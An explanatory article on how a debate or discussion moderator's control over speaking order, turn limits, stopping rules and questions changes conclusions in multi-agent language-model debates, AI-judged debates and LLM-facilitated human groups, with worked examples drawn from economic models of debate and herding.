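# How a moderator's control over turns, time and questions shapes AI debate and deliberation

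## What does a moderator control in a debate or discussion that involves AI?

A moderator is whoever controls the procedure of a discussion: who speaks first and for how long, which questions participants must answer, and when the discussion ends. In discussions that involve AI, the moderator can be a person, a language model, or a short program that steps through a fixed list of speakers. The moderator's choices about procedure can change the conclusion a group reaches, sometimes without the moderator arguing for it.

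*When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) gives an example in which three language models debate a multiple-choice question from mechanical engineering. A key is the small metal piece that locks a shaft to a hub, and the models had to say which criterion engineers use to select its profile dimensions from standard tables. The correct answer is the diameter of the shaft. Two of the debaters were copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a weaker model that picks the thickness of the key when it answers alone. The third was the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answers correctly alone. A program had the two weak copies speak first and the strong model last, told all of them to explain their answers "very briefly", ran four rounds, and took the majority of the final answers. The strong model read two messages in favour of thickness and chose thickness too. All three models kept that answer to the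 end, so the correct one never entered the discussion.

The researchers then ran the same debate but told the strong model to challenge flaws in the others' reasoning and resist changing its answer without strong counter-evidence. This time it kept the correct answer, the shaft diameter, and its argument persuaded both weak copies to switch in the second round. Because this was only one question, it shows that this can happen but not how often.

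### Three settings

The debate about the key is an example of multi-agent debate, in which several language-model agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own before the system takes a final answer. The moderator in this method is usually an orchestrator, the program or model that runs the group and decides which agent acts next and what it sees.

In another kind of debate, the models argue in front of a judge, who decides which side is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this as a way to train AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In their zero-sum game, two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that a judge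 who could not have found the answer alone can still recognise it at the end. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a version in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of little-known scientific and technological topics, with humans and weaker models as judges.

In the third setting, a model moderates a discussion among people. A facilitator is a moderator that helps a human group discuss but does not decide for it. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, put 414 people into groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a faculty job. They used a hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the best option only if its members share facts that each holds privately. Every member saw six ratings per candidate, four that everybody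 had and two that nobody else had, so the group held ten in total. Each member's own ratings favored a different candidate. The task suits the study of moderators because the group has all the facts it needs from the start, so a wrong choice means the members failed to share and combine them. In two of the three conditions, a facilitator built on GPT-5 followed the chat. It could post a summary, encourage a quiet member to contribute or play devil's advocate, but it did not have access to the candidates' ratings.

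### The powers

A moderator controls the order in which participants speak. In a sequential debate, they speak one after another, and each sees the earlier contributions. In a simultaneous debate, they write each round without seeing what the others write in that round. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 debate designs from 141 papers and classed 42.4% as sequential, 47.0% as simultaneous and 8.0% as a mix of the two. In one version of ChatEval, a much-cited system for evaluating texts, models named Alice, Bob and Carol always speak in that order. In another, they all write at once and read the results afterwards.

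Irving and colleagues suspected that going first might help or hurt a debater. They suggested having debaters make their statements simultaneously, playing each debate twice with the positions swapped, or compensating the disadvantaged side with points, as Go players do. Carro and colleagues chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges leaned towards the second speaker. A judge still has to read one side's text before the other's, so they also produced every debate in two versions with the arguments swapped, which gave 200 debates from 100 pairs of claims.

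Limits on turn length can serve different purposes. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater 100 words a turn, to keep the attention of human judges. Irving and colleagues wanted short statements for safety. They thought a single short sentence was unlikely to manipulate a judge into doing something dangerous, so a debater who tried would need several, and the opponent could point out the attempt. In the debate about the key, the models were told to write "very briefly" but were given no word limit, so a wordy model could take up more of the page. In the same experiments, models that Xu and colleagues had told to be extraverted generally wrote longer justifications than models told to be reserved.

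Someone also has to decide when the discussion ends. Xu and colleagues fixed the number of rounds at four after a pilot on 50 questions, in which agreement and accuracy had mostly levelled off by the fourth round. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) made the ending depend on the votes. Twelve models played the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, and in most runs eleven started at guilty and one, Juror 8, at not guilty. The program called a vote every twelve turns and declared a hung jury after three votes in a row without a change. Seventeen of the eighteen runs ended in a hung jury, the shortest after 36 turns, an average of three per juror. Ersoz interprets these endings as real deadlock. They may be, but the rule doesn't separate a juror that would never have changed its vote from one that would have changed it at turn 70, and no run came near the cap of 150 turns.

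With people, the limit is more often a length of time. Córdova and colleagues set a minimum of five minutes before a group could vote, which guards against hasty agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) set a maximum of five minutes for groups dividing money among charities, which can cut off a late objection.

In a text debate, a model normally delivers its whole turn at once, so the closest a moderator can come to interrupting it is to deny it the next turn. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, tried this with three models that forecast inflation. A fourth model ranked them after the first round. Higher-ranked models were more likely to speak early in the second and final round, and the lowest-ranked model did not speak in it, so it could not answer the others. In a chat among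 people, a facilitator interrupts by posting a message. The system that Córdova and colleagues built drops its own message if a participant writes something while it is still composing. In the charity study, participants' most common complaint about the facilitator that summarised was that it should interrupt less.

A moderator can also leave the order open and pick each speaker as the discussion goes on. *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), a system in which model agents plan a group trip, offers several rules for who speaks next. The agents can speak in a fixed rotation or in random order, the current speaker can invite the next, or a facilitator can speak after every contribution and name who follows. Other options guarantee every agent a turn per cycle or let an agent pass. In Ersoz's jury, a model chose the speakers under a rule that secured speaking time for Juror 8 even when no other juror agreed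 with him.

A moderator can also control the questions, and whoever asks them decides which parts of a case anyone has to defend. A static judge, like those in Carro and colleagues' study, only reads the debate. An interactive judge can ask questions or comment while the debate runs, as in the human experiments of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Carro and colleagues also tested consultancy, a comparison condition in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge questions it. Facilitators ask questions too. In one of the two strategies Parisi and colleagues tested, the model stepped in at particular failures of discussion, most often when people agreed too early or gave no reasons.

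### Fixed programs as moderators

A program with no opinions can exercise all of these powers. *Think-Before-Speak* (2026) simulates group discussion using an orchestrator that follows what the paper calls "objective rules". When several agents want to answer the same remark, the orchestrator gives the floor to the one with the shortest estimated thinking time and makes the others wait. The rule ignores what the agents are about to say, but it favours quick replies. If the agents that need longer tend to hold a different view, they express it only after the discussion has moved on.

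Motger and colleagues find a role they call "leader", also known as moderator, in 17.2% (about 26) of 151 published system designs. A leader manages turns, speakers or the structure of the discussion. In one system the leader also changes the list of participants as the debate develops, and in another it also filters which contributions advance. Judges are more common, at 38.4%, and summarisers appear in 21.9%. The categories overlap because one agent may hold several roles. The search for papers ended in July 2025, so newer systems are missing.

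The other 83% or so of debates are also moderated, because code determines who writes when and what each agent reads. Few studies measure the effects of this control. Motger and colleagues observe that studies of sequential debate seldom control the order of the agents as an experimental variable, or even report it. In the hiring study, human groups without a facilitator also had rules set for them. The platform imposed a minimum time and promised a bonus only for a unanimous correct vote, but within those rules anyone could write at any time.

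### Accuracy, influence and steering

Accuracy and influence are two measures that help show what a procedure has changed. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the final answer is correct. Influence is the share of cases in which the group ends on a given side's answer, counting only cases where the two sides start with different answers and the group ends on one of them. Xu and colleagues calculate influence from the answers the models give alone, before any debate. If the strong model's answer is *a*<sub>S</sub>, the weak side's is *a*<sub>W</sub> and the debate's is *a*<sub>F</sub>, they keep the questions where *a*<sub>S</sub> ≠ *a*<sub>W</sub> and *a*<sub>F</sub> equals one of the two, which is around 45% of all questions. The strong side's influence is the share of these where *a*<sub>F</sub> = *a*<sub>S</sub>, and the weak side's is the remainder.

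Speaking order can change a model's influence without changing the team's accuracy. One team combined two copies of Mistral Small with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strong model, on 198 graduate-level science questions. The team got 53.54% right whether the strong model spoke first or last, but that model's influence fell from 64.44% when it spoke first to 41.76% when it spoke last.

Some invented numbers show how that is possible. Suppose a new speaking order changes the final answer on ten disputed questions from the strong side's to the weak side's. The strong side was right on four of them, the weak side was right on another four, and both were wrong on the remaining two. The debate loses four correct answers and gains four, so accuracy stays the same even though all ten changes affect the measure of influence. Accuracy can also change through questions on which both sides began with the same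 answer or the debate ended with a third one. Two procedures with equal accuracy may therefore get different questions wrong. This team was not typical, because across all the teams accuracy also fell when the strong model spoke last, though by much less than influence did.

Many discussions have no correct answer, so accuracy can't be used to judge a moderator's effect on them. A more useful measure is steering, which is any change the moderator causes in what a group decides, whether or not anyone intends it. Detecting steering requires comparable groups with a different moderator or none. Parisi and colleagues compared groups with and without a facilitator as they divided a donation among charities. The facilitators did not significantly change how far people agreed on the division, but some charities received a few percentage points more or less than in groups without a facilitator. Based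 on the transcripts, the researchers suspect that the facilitators gave outlying proposals more weight by repeatedly restating the splits people had proposed, including unusual ones. They had not planned the charity-by-charity analysis as a main test, so the result for any single charity is less certain than the general warning that facilitators can steer a group's decision.

### Procedure and advocacy

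A moderator exercises procedural control when it allots turns, time and questions. It becomes an advocate when it argues for a side or supplies a side with arguments. The program in the debate about the key exercised only procedural control. The "director" model in *MASCOT* (2026), a system of several companion agents that talk with a user, clearly does both. It picks the next speaker and writes instructions on what that speaker should bring up and in what tone. The devil's advocate in the hiring study falls between the two. It contributes content by suggesting an alternative, but it does so because the group agreed quickly, and the facilitator does not know which candidate is best.

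Telling a model to be neutral rules out open advocacy but little else. In the two live studies of *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026), the facilitator had instructions to remain neutral on politically contested motions. Participants still moved slightly towards the motions, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale, though the discussion itself may well account for that. The researchers nonetheless warn that such agents could be misused to steer groups, and they had their facilitator cite the written rules behind each decision so that others could audit the decisions.

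A moderator can also favor one side through procedure alone. Ersoz's rule for choosing speakers protected Juror 8 by name, and in the runs that used the film's opening vote, Juror 8 always began at not guilty, so the rule always gave that side extra protection. A moderator who wanted an acquittal but could not argue for one might have picked the same rule, although it would have done little good. Only one of the eighteen runs ended in acquittal, and that run had no assigned opening votes.

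## Why would the rules of a debate change its conclusion?

Economists have described two ways the rules of a debate can change its conclusion even if nobody lies and everyone reasons well. A listener with time for only a few arguments will decide differently depending on who is allowed to present them and in what order. Speakers who hear one another may also stop reporting what they privately know once earlier statements point the other way.

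### A listener with time for two arguments

Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a case with five aspects, numbered 1 to 5. Each aspect favours one of two debaters, here called Ann and Ben, and the right decision is for whoever has at least three. Ann and Ben both know the whole case and want to win, while the listener starts out knowing nothing. Debaters can reveal an aspect only if it favours their own side, so they can leave things out but cannot lie. A listener with time for three arguments could ask Ann for three and rule for her if she produced them, but Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two.

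Five aspects with two possible values each make 32 possible cases. Each set of rules includes a procedure and a "persuasion rule", which determines what the listener concludes from the arguments. For each set, the researchers count the cases the listener gets wrong when both debaters play as well as they can.

Suppose only Ann speaks. If any two arguments are enough to win, she wins wrongly in all ten cases where exactly two aspects favour her. The listener does better by requiring either two arguments from aspects 1, 2 and 3, or both from aspects 4 and 5. If at least three aspects favour Ann, two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly in four cases, and no other rule for a single speaker does better.

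If each debater makes one argument without hearing the other's, the best rules give five errors on average. One such rule arranges the aspects in a circle and lets Ben win only if his argument is next to Ann's. In ten of the cases, each debater has to guess what the other will pick, and each is equally likely to win.

The best procedure is sequential. Ann makes one argument, Ben replies with one, and the listener applies this rule:

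| Ann argues | Ben wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

This picks the wrong winner in three of the 32 possible cases. Ann wrongly wins when only aspects 1 and 2, or only aspects 3 and 4, favour her, and she wrongly loses when only aspects 1, 3 and 5 do. If all cases are equally likely, the error rate is 9.4% for sequential debate, 12.5% for a single speaker and 15.6% for simultaneous debate.

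Under the rule in the table, Ann wins if she argues 1 and Ben replies with 3, but she also wins if she argues 3 and Ben replies with 1. All five aspects carry equal weight, so a listener who just counted would call both exchanges a draw. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains a pair like this. This is because Ben's reply also shows what he could not say. If aspect 2 had favoured him, he would have used it against aspect 1. By replying with 3, he in effect admits that Ann has 2 as well, which puts her ahead two to one with two aspects unknown and gives her a 75% chance of a majority. If he replies with 2 instead, her chance drops to 20%.

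People seem to sense this. The researchers asked 38 students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing that education has improved in most of the world's capitals. An opponent cites a decline in Bangkok, and the students have time to cite an improvement in only one of Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In a debate about which of two television channels is better, 69% of 58 students would answer a report on Tuesday's programmes with Wednesday's report rather than Thursday's. Skipping Wednesday looks like a concession. These were small surveys about which reply people would choose, so they don't show that listeners draw the inferences in the table.

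Sequential debate is best only if the listener uses a good persuasion rule. Glazer and Rubinstein also try an easily stated rule, under which Ben must answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. With this rule, sequential debate produces seven errors, compared with four under the best one-speaker rule. A moderator who changes the speaking order without knowing how the judge interprets replies could make the decision worse.

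The results also depend on debaters having to show evidence for every claim. If Ann can make claims without proof, the listener can ask her to name three aspects that favour her and let Ben win only if he proves her wrong about one of them. This procedure makes no errors, and the listener checks at most one fact. Irving and colleagues' proposal for AI debate similarly spares the judge from verifying a whole argument if the opponent can point to its weakest step.

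### Experts who follow the speaker before them

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, the debaters know everything and want opposite things. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) instead models a committee of experts who each know a little and want to look well informed. The question has two possible answers. Each expert receives a private signal that is right with probability *r*, and everyone knows the value of *r*. The signals are independent given the truth. The experts speak in turn, each naming one answer. Later the truth comes out, and employers compare it with what each expert said.

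Suppose the first expert, who is right 80% of the time, says A, and the second, who is right 60% of the time, has a signal pointing to B. The first expert's statement gives odds of 4 to 1 for A, while the second expert's signal gives only 1.5 to 1 for B, so she still thinks A is about 73% likely. Saying B would probably make her look wrong, so she would say A whatever her signal was. The others know this, so they learn nothing from her answer. In general, an expert whose signal is right with probability *r* reports it only while the shared belief in an answer lies between 1 − *r* and *r*, and outside that range she herds, meaning she gives the favored answer regardless of her signal.

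Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that speakers in their model behave the same way even if they care only about being right, not about their reputation. *Steering the Herd* (2025), which studies agents of differing accuracy, gives the same range. When the shared belief leaves that range, agents' private signals stop affecting what they do, so the group stops learning from them. Economists call this an information cascade.

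An old remedy is to let the least expert speak first. In capital cases, the Talmud has the lesser judges give their opinions before the senior ones. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that this order can fail with as few as four experts. In their example, the experts are right 62.5%, 64.3%, 73.5% and 83.3% of the time, which corresponds to odds of about 1.67, 1.8, 2.78 and 5 to 1. When signals are independent, their odds multiply.

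Suppose the three less skilled experts have signals for A and the best expert has a signal for B. The three signals together give odds of 8.3 to 1 for A, and the best expert's signal gives 5 to 1 for B, so the evidence favours A. If the experts speak in order of increasing skill, the first two say A and move the odds to 3 to 1. The second-best expert's signal has a strength of only 2.78 to 1, so she would say A whatever her signal was, and the listeners ignore her. The best expert then says B, which moves the odds to 5 to 3 for B, and the committee chooses B. If the last two experts swap places, the best expert says B before the second-best expert speaks. The second-best expert's answer then depends on her signal, so when she says A, the odds move to 5 to 3 for A and the committee chooses A.

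With four experts whose skills the moderator knows, some speaking order always recovers all the useful information, though which order depends on the skills. With five experts of nearly equal skill, no order can recover it all. Once the first two agree, everyone after them repeats their view regardless of their own information, so the group can follow two signals over three that point the other way. Ottaviani and Sørensen construct a five-member committee that makes worse decisions after one member becomes more accurate, although the moderator picks the best order both before and after the change.

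Having everyone report at once avoids the problem if the two answers start out equally likely and the decision-maker weighs each report by the expert's skill. It can fail if one answer starts out ahead. In an invented example, answer A starts with a 65% probability. An expert who is right 60% of the time would say A whatever her signal, so her report adds no information if everyone reports at once. But if a colleague who is right 70% of the time speaks first and says B, the probability of A falls to 44%. Her signal can now change which answer is more likely, so she has a reason to report it.

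### A worked example with invented numbers

Three agents must choose between two answers that are equally likely at the start. Two weak agents have private signals that are right 60% of the time, and a strong agent has one that is right 80% of the time. The signals are independent, and all the agents know how accurate each one is. Each agent speaks once, honestly naming the answer it finds more likely given its own signal and what it has heard. If the two answers seem equally likely, it goes with its own signal. Each statement counts as a vote, and the majority wins.

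If the strong agent speaks first, the odds that its answer is right are 4 to 1. The odds for a weak agent's own signal are only 1.5 to 1, so both weak agents repeat what the strong one said. The group is right whenever the strong agent is, which is 80% of the time.

If the weak agents speak first, the first names the answer its signal favours. A contrary signal in the second agent exactly cancels the first, so the second also goes with its own signal. The strong agent faces odds of at most 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 against its signal, which is less than 4 to 1, so it too keeps its own answer. The three votes are therefore independent. The majority is right if the strong agent and at least one weak agent are right, or if the strong agent is wrong and both weak agents are right:

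0.8 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.672 + 0.072 = 0.744

So when the weak agents speak first, the group's vote is right 74.4% of the time. Herding helps this group because an equal vote gives the weak agents too much weight, which they correct by copying the strong one. A judge who heard the same three statements and weighed them by accuracy would side with the strong agent and be right 80% of the time in either order. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove more generally that if one expert's signal outweighs all the others combined, every speaking order works equally well for a listener who weighs the experts by skill.

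Now take four agents who are right 60% of the time and one who is right 70% of the time. If the strong agent speaks first, its answer carries odds of 2.33 to 1, still more than 1.5, so everyone copies it and the group is right 70% of the time. In a simultaneous vote, all five follow their own signals. At least two of the four weak agents are right with probability 0.8208, and at least three with probability 0.4752. The majority is then right with probability

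0.7 × 0.8208 + 0.3 × 0.4752 ≈ 0.717

A simultaneous vote therefore gives 71.7% and beats strong-first, because here the four extra signals are worth more than the copying.

Putting the strong agent last is worse than either. If the first two weak agents agree, the next two copy them, which decides the vote before the strong agent speaks. If the first two disagree, the next two decide the vote if they agree with each other. The strong agent affects the result only when both pairs split, so the group is right with probability 0.36 + 0.48 × (0.36 + 0.48 × 0.7) ≈ 0.694.

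The best order for this team has the strong agent speak third. If the first two disagree, which happens 48% of the time, the others follow the strong agent and are right 70% of the time. If the first two agree and the strong agent contradicts them, the odds are almost even (2.33 against 2.25), so the fourth speaker's signal decides the vote. As a result, the group ends up right 88% of the time when the first two agree on the right answer, and 42% of the time when they agree on the wrong one:

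0.48 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.88 + 0.16 × 0.42 = 0.72

| Procedure | Two agents at 60%, one at 80% | Four agents at 60%, one at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent first | 80.0% | 70.0% |
| Strong agent in the middle | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| Strong agent last | 74.4% | 69.4% |
| Simultaneous vote | 74.4% | 71.7% |
| All signals weighed by accuracy | 80.0% | 72.1% |

No order is best in every case. The middle position does well for both teams, but with six weak agents instead of four, a simultaneous vote does better, at 73.8% against the middle position's still 72.0%. The best choice depends on how far apart the agents' skills are, how many agents there are, how the group counts votes and how agents break ties. If an agent facing a tie copied the previous speaker instead of following its own signal, weak-first would give the three-agent team only 60%, because the second weak agent would always repeat the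 first one's vote.

The example also assumes that agents cannot revise their votes, whereas the similar teams that Xu and colleagues tested had four rounds. If ideal agents like those in the example could change their votes in a second round, they would do at least as well with the strong one last, because by then they would have heard everything useful. Accuracy in the real debates fell with the strong model last, so those models must depart from the assumptions somewhere.

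### Who gains from the first and the last word

A moderator who sets the speaking order may also help one side. In common-law trials, the prosecution or plaintiff presents evidence before the defendant. In *The Order of Presentation in Trials*, D'Agostino and Seidmann (2021) ask who benefits from this order. Their model assumes that witnesses cannot lie, both sides can call the same witnesses, and the judge draws sensible conclusions from what each side leaves out. They find that neither side ever prefers to go first and that either may prefer to go second, because the second side can bring out whatever the first one hid.

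In their example, the prosecution sometimes holds direct proof of guilt. If the defendant goes first, the prosecution may not need to show this proof, because the threat of using it is enough to stop a guilty defendant from offering a misleading defence. The judge then sees the same evidence against a guilty defendant as against one kind of innocent defendant, and may convict both. If the prosecution goes first, it has to present any proof it has, so the judge can tell the two apart.

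The advantage can reverse when the two sides hold different evidence. *The First and Last Word in Debates* (D'Agostino and Seidmann, 2020), which uses an earlier version of the model, gives examples in which a side prefers to go first. Going second lets a side choose the best reply in each situation, but the judge anticipates those replies, and a reply that helps in one situation can make the same side less credible in another. Going first can avoid this problem because the side can't adapt its case to what the other side says.

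The speaking order also affects which arguments debaters should use. *Effective Persuasion* (Chen and Olszewski, 2014) models debaters who want to move an audience's belief and who mind losing ground more than they enjoy gaining it. If each further gain or loss also matters less than the last, the first speaker should lead with the weaker argument, and the second should match the strength of the argument the first speaker used. So if a moderator swaps the speakers, good debaters will change what they say. Experiments that present the same fixed texts in both orders cannot detect this change.

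### Rules that discourage people from speaking

In these models, everyone who gets a turn uses it. Dickson, Hafer and Landa (2008), in *Rules of Debate*, tested whether the rules affect people's willingness to argue at all. They ran a laboratory game with 165 participants in groups of two speakers and one listener. One speaker wanted the listener to choose 0 and the other wanted 10. The listener's best number was 0 or 10 with equal probability, and nobody knew which. Each speaker could send an argument or stay silent. An argument that matched the listener's best number revealed that number. Each player earned 100 tokens minus the square of the distance between the listener's choice and the number that player wanted.

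If both speakers stay silent, the listener's safest choice is 5, and everyone earns 75. If both argue, the listener learns the truth, and each speaker earns 100 or 0, an average of 50. The two speakers together are therefore better off staying silent, but the listener is better off if they argue.

In one version, listeners learned nothing from an unconvincing argument because they did not know which speaker had sent it. Under simultaneous rules, each speaker then gains by arguing, whatever the other does. Arguing alone brings an average of 87.5 tokens, while staying silent as the other argues brings 37.5. Under sequential rules, a speaker who had not yet argued could always reply, so a first argument was likely to provoke a second. Speakers argued 67.1% of the time under simultaneous rules, compared with 34.7% for first movers under sequential rules. The gap grew with practice, as the first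 movers' rate fell from 51.3% in the first five rounds to 20.0% in the last five. The right to reply left listeners less informed, and in the last five rounds they learned enough to identify their best number in 42.5% of sequential debates, compared with 65.9% of simultaneous ones.

In the other version, the listener knew who had sent each argument, so an unconvincing one revealed that the opposite number was best. *Learning from Debate* (Dickson, Hafer and Landa, 2015), the published version of the study, describes this as the risk of alienating a listener whom the speaker fails to persuade. Speakers in this version argued roughly a third of the time under both sets of rules.

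The theory correctly predicted the direction of these differences but not always their size. It predicted that everyone would argue in the simultaneous version where people learned nothing from failed arguments, but people stayed silent a third of the time. Several participants wrote that they had done so out of fairness, so that everyone would get the 75 tokens. A later theoretical paper, *Optimal Institutions for Majoritarian Debate* (Hafer and Landa, 2015), suggests that a moderator can remove the incentive to hold back. It shows that some rules always lead debaters to reveal everything before a majority vote, and that a key condition is letting speakers reopen the debate before each vote.

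### Where language models may depart from the theory

The herding calculation assumes independent signals, but copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. Suppose the weak agents in the invented example always received identical signals. With the strong agent last, the two weak ones would outvote it every time they were wrong, and the three-agent team's accuracy would fall from 74.4% to 60%. In the five-agent team, a simultaneous vote would also give 60%, while strong-first would still give 70%, reversing their earlier ranking. A moderator would therefore need to know how similar the agents are as well as how accurate they are.

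*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports tests in which agents assessed applications in sequence. Small models agreed with one another about 90% of the time and corrected about 20% of errors. Models with at least 70 billion parameters agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected less than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to cascades, in which agents copy earlier answers, but the models could also have agreed because they made the same errors from the start. A moderator who hides earlier answers would prevent copying but not shared errors.

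Language models may also give other agents' choices more weight than an ideal reasoner would. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents from 13 models choose and recommend songs one after another. The agents saw the titles and lyrics of 48 newly generated songs, and in some populations they also saw how many earlier agents had recommended each one. In those populations, the recommendations moved away from what agents of the same model chose independently. Measured as a distance between distributions, this shift was about nine times as large as the one among people in an earlier experiment with music downloads. When the list was also sorted by popularity, the shift was about four times as large as people's, because people herded more in that condition too. The first 30 agents' choices predicted a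 song's later success better than its independent appeal did in all 13 models when the list was sorted, and in 12 when it was not.

People in the earlier experiment listened to real music and chose downloads, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human comparison as qualitative. There is also no correct choice of song, so the study cannot establish how much herding would have been reasonable. Susceptibility to herding varied a great deal between models. Models built for extended reasoning herded less on average, and susceptibility fell as models scored higher on a general index of capability. Newer models may therefore fit the theory better, although a trend across 13 models does not prove it.

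Even a model that reasons well needs information about how accurate the others are. In the theory, everyone knows every speaker's accuracy, but a real orchestrator has to estimate it, for instance from each model's size or, as Xu and colleagues suggest, from how well it answers test questions on its own. If the agents themselves lack this information, a weak agent may fail to defer to a strong one, and a strong agent may defer to two weak ones.

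Unlike Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts, who can only name an answer, a language model can write that the group's answer looks more likely but that its own calculation came out differently. Later speakers would then still get its private information, and the cascade need not start. Whether a model explains itself this way depends partly on the moderator, who can ask each agent for its evidence before its verdict or, as in the debate about the key, tell everyone to be very brief.

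Glazer and Rubinstein's model applies less well to debates in which AI debaters can invent evidence, because its debaters can hide facts but never fabricate them. Its listener's decision rule, however, may suit machines better than people. Few human judges would follow a table in which argument 3 fails against argument 1 and argument 1 fails against argument 3, but a program could easily apply it. The incentive to stay silent in Dickson and colleagues' game is absent from most AI debates, where the program prompts each debater to give an argument on its turn. That incentive could return in systems that let an agent pass, if training had rewarded the agent for the group's final decision.

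## Does it matter who speaks first?

When language models debate in turn and then vote, a model wins more of its disagreements if it speaks first than if it speaks last. But a model that reads a finished list of answers gives more weight to those near the end. Limited evidence suggests that people judging a debate lean towards the first speaker.

### Two weak models and a strong one

The debate about the shaft key was one of nearly 16,000 that Xu and colleagues ran in the most thorough test of speaking order. Each team had two copies of a weak model and one stronger model. The ten teams drew on seven models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and Mistral families, and in each team the strong model scored higher than the weak one when both answered alone. Every team debated the same 798 multiple-choice questions twice, once with the strong model speaking first and once with it speaking last. In both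 orders the weak copies spoke one directly after the other, so the second received the first one's answer before giving its own.

The strong model's influence was 79.84% when it spoke first and 58.83% when it spoke last. Only the first message in a sequential debate is independent, so the researchers had to collect each side's answer outside the debate to know which questions the two sides disputed. If they had used the strong model's first message as its starting position, the debate about the key would have appeared to contain no disagreement, and the measure would have missed the effect they wanted to study.

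The questions came from four tests. MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond has very hard science questions, SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines, and AQuA-RAT has algebra word problems.

| Test | Strong model's influence: first | Last | Team's accuracy: strong model first | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.21% | 63.15% | 75.00% | 73.90% |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.75% | 53.63% | 60.71% | 58.59% |
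| SuperGPQA | 81.06% | 45.23% | 53.95% | 49.30% |
| AQuA-RAT | 81.35% | 73.32% | 85.45% | 83.95% |
| Average | 79.84% | 58.83% | 68.78% | 66.43% |

The strong model had more influence when it spoke first in all 40 combinations of team and test, by 0.14 to 58.54 points. The largest difference was for the team of Gemini 2.5 Flash and two copies of Flash-Lite on SuperGPQA, the same team and test as in the debate about the key. Accuracy was higher with the strong model first in 30 of the 40 combinations, lower in eight and equal in two.

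Speaking order affected accuracy much less than it affected influence. About 45% of the questions count towards influence, so a difference of 21 points means that around nine questions in every hundred went to the weak side because the strong model spoke last. The team lost only about two correct answers in every hundred.

Speaking last reduced a model's influence less when the model was far more accurate than its partners. Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 72% alone, won about 87% of its disagreements when it spoke first and 69% when it spoke last. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53% alone, at least eight points more than any of its partners. It won about 73% when it spoke first but only 48% when it spoke last, so two copies of a weaker model beat it slightly more often than not. Across all teams, each extra point of lead in solo accuracy reduced the effect of order on influence by about 0.39 points.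 Xu and colleagues found no such pattern in the effect of order on accuracy.

Even the worse order beat the strong model working alone, which averaged 62.32%. The researchers take this as a sign that the weak models contributed useful information. That may be right, but the strong model answered only once when alone and four times in a debate, so some of the gain could come from the extra chances to reconsider.

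### One against one

The strong model never spoke between the two weak ones, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of speaking first from the disadvantage of following two speakers who agree. Weak copies of the same model often give the same answer, so a strong model that speaks last usually starts by facing a united majority.

Debates between two agents avoid this problem. In *Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), pairs of agents argued opposite sides of controversial topics until one convinced the other. The agent that started won about 68% of debates with Llama 3.1, 66% with GPT-OSS, and 58% to 62% with Mistral Small. It made little difference whether the starter argued for or against the proposition, except with Mistral Small, where starters who argued against did somewhat better. The experiment was mainly about rudeness, so in many of the debates one agent was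 told to be toxic, but the starter had an advantage with or without that instruction.

Even if order had no effect on how persuasive an argument is, the starter would have some advantage, because the second speaker gets the first opportunity to concede. Suppose each agent has the same chance of conceding every time it replies, and debates last eight turns on average, close to the length of the polite debates in this experiment. The starter would then win 7/13 of them, or about 54%. The observed figures are higher, so this is probably only part of the explanation. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold suggest, but did not directly test, that training models to please people makes them too ready to agree with whatever they have just read. This would affect the second speaker first.

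### Making the strong model harder to persuade

Xu and colleagues also tried to repair the damage without changing the order. They kept the strong model last and gave one side or the other a personality through written instructions. They told a disagreeable model to keep its answer unless it met strong counter-evidence, the same instruction that saved the correct answer in the debate about the key. They told an agreeable model to accommodate the others' reasoning and lean towards compromise. The table compares each version with debates in which the strong model also spoke last but no model had a personality.

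| Change | Strong model's influence | Team's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model disagreeable | +9.55 points | +1.64 points |
| Strong model agreeable | −11.07 | −5.13 |
| Weak models disagreeable | −4.84 | −2.42 |
| Weak models agreeable | +3.76 | −0.02 |
| Strong model disagreeable, weak models agreeable | +12.60 | +0.80 |
| No personalities, strong model moved to first | +21.01 | +2.34 |

Making the strong model disagreeable restored about 70% of the accuracy lost when it spoke last, but less than half of its lost influence. Accuracy rose most on SuperGPQA, by 3.7 points, where speaking last had reduced it the most. Disagreeable models did not write consistently longer answers than agreeable ones, so length alone does not explain the gains.

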